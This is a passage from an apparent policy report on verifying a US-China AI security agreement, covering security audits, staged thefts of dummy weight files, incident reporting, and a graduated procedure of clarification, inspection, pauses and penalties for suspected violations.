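Audits would expose the fewest company secrets if each government inspected its own companies and told the other only whether they passed. But a government could protect a national champion by passing it despite careless security. Auditors from a third country would be more credible, provided both powers trusted them to keep what they saw confidential. A useful compromise might be for the two governments to agree on a checklist and have third-country auditors repeat a random sample of the national inspections.

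Red-team tests measure how well security works in practice, so they are harder to pass with paperwork alone. A developer could store a worthless file of the same size as the model weights, protect it in the same way, and challenge the team to copy it. Even repeated failures would leave doubt, because if similar attackers had a one-in-four chance of success at each attempt, ten independent attempts would all fail about 6 per cent of the time. No affordable test could imitate the billion-dollar operation that RAND's highest security level is meant to withstand, but minimum security against terrorists does not require withstanding one. The developer should repair any flaws before telling the rival that the test took place, and should never share the method of attack.

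The main weakness of incident reports is that a company that files none may either have good security or be unable to detect intruders. Staged thefts could help distinguish these cases. If a red team copied the dummy file without warning the company, the two governments could see whether a report arrived within the agreed few days. This would test the company's alertness and honesty, but not its government's, because officials who knew about the exercise would make sure the report went through.

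Inspectors have a better chance of catching large-scale use of stolen weights. If monitored data centres had to keep a history of every model they ran, a stolen model would lack a credible account of its training. A terrorist group that ran the model on a few chips in an ordinary office would escape this check. Verification is therefore weakest against the group the security agreement is mainly meant to stop, and the two powers would have to rely on prevention.

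### Judging and answering a suspected violation

An agreement needs a procedure for deciding how to interpret an alarm. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) separates the institution that resolves disputes and penalises violations from the rules of an AI agreement and the technical tools for checking them. The paper covers only the tools, as does most research on sensors and secure chips.

Nuclear inspection offers a partial model for handling suspected violations. The IAEA investigates, then refers apparent violations to governments, mainly by reporting them to the UN Security Council. Referral to the Council would not work for an agreement between the United States and China, since each could veto any action against itself. A joint commission would be more suitable, perhaps with experts from other countries to advise on the technical evidence. The two governments would still decide what to do, but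 a government that ignored the experts would find it harder to persuade allies that its rival had cheated.

Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly forceful responses to ambiguous evidence. Suppose sensors at a declared Chinese data centre with 32,000 advanced chips detect undeclared work. If the work is a leading training run that has just begun, it could finish in about 90 days, so each response needs a deadline.

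1. **Clarification.** The United States asks for an explanation, perhaps through the channel for AI incidents that the two governments announced in September 2026. China has three days to reply. The operator may have changed its software and forgotten to update the declaration.
2. **Focused investigation.** If the answer is unconvincing, inspectors spend two weeks checking more records, interviewing technicians and visiting the site.
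3. **More intrusive tests.** For another two weeks, the trusted cluster may release more than a simple verdict. The operator's own employees examine the code first, and American inspectors see it only if doubts remain.
4. **Precautionary pause.** China switches off the cluster while the inquiry continues.
5. **Partial penalty.** If the evidence is strong but incomplete, the United States suspends part of what it owes under the agreement, such as a share of promised chip deliveries.

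The first three steps would take about a month, leaving two months before the training run could finish. If the alarm suggested something faster, the pause should come sooner. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, switching off 32,000 chips for two weeks would cost about $21 million, which is very little compared with the damage from a mistaken attack. A rival could still abuse the procedure to slow a competitor, so the agreement might limit the number of pauses each side could demand, or make the accuser pay when an inquiry found nothing.

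Partial penalties deal with a state that commits many small violations, each too ambiguous to prove. If every doubtful case brought some penalty, the state could not build up a large advantage by explaining each one away as a misunderstanding. Refusing to cooperate should itself count as a violation, as it can in nuclear inspections. Otherwise a guilty state could keep inspectors out and point to the lack of evidence.

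Investigators would also have to find out who was responsible. A company might break the rules without its government's knowledge, or a foreign customer might deceive the company that rented out the chips. Baker and colleagues propose requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations on their premises. A prompt report would point to the customer, while failure to report would suggest that the host was involved or had not been paying attention.

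Sabotage would become a reasonable option only after these steps, and even then a state could first try sanctions, wider export controls or withdrawal from its own commitments. Baker and colleagues list cyberattacks and physical strikes among possible enforcement measures, but hope that the prospect of such severe responses would deter violations. The most difficult case is a hidden data centre whose owner denies that it exists. With no declared cluster to pause and no sensor readings to examine, the rival might have to decide how to respond using only its own intelligence reports.
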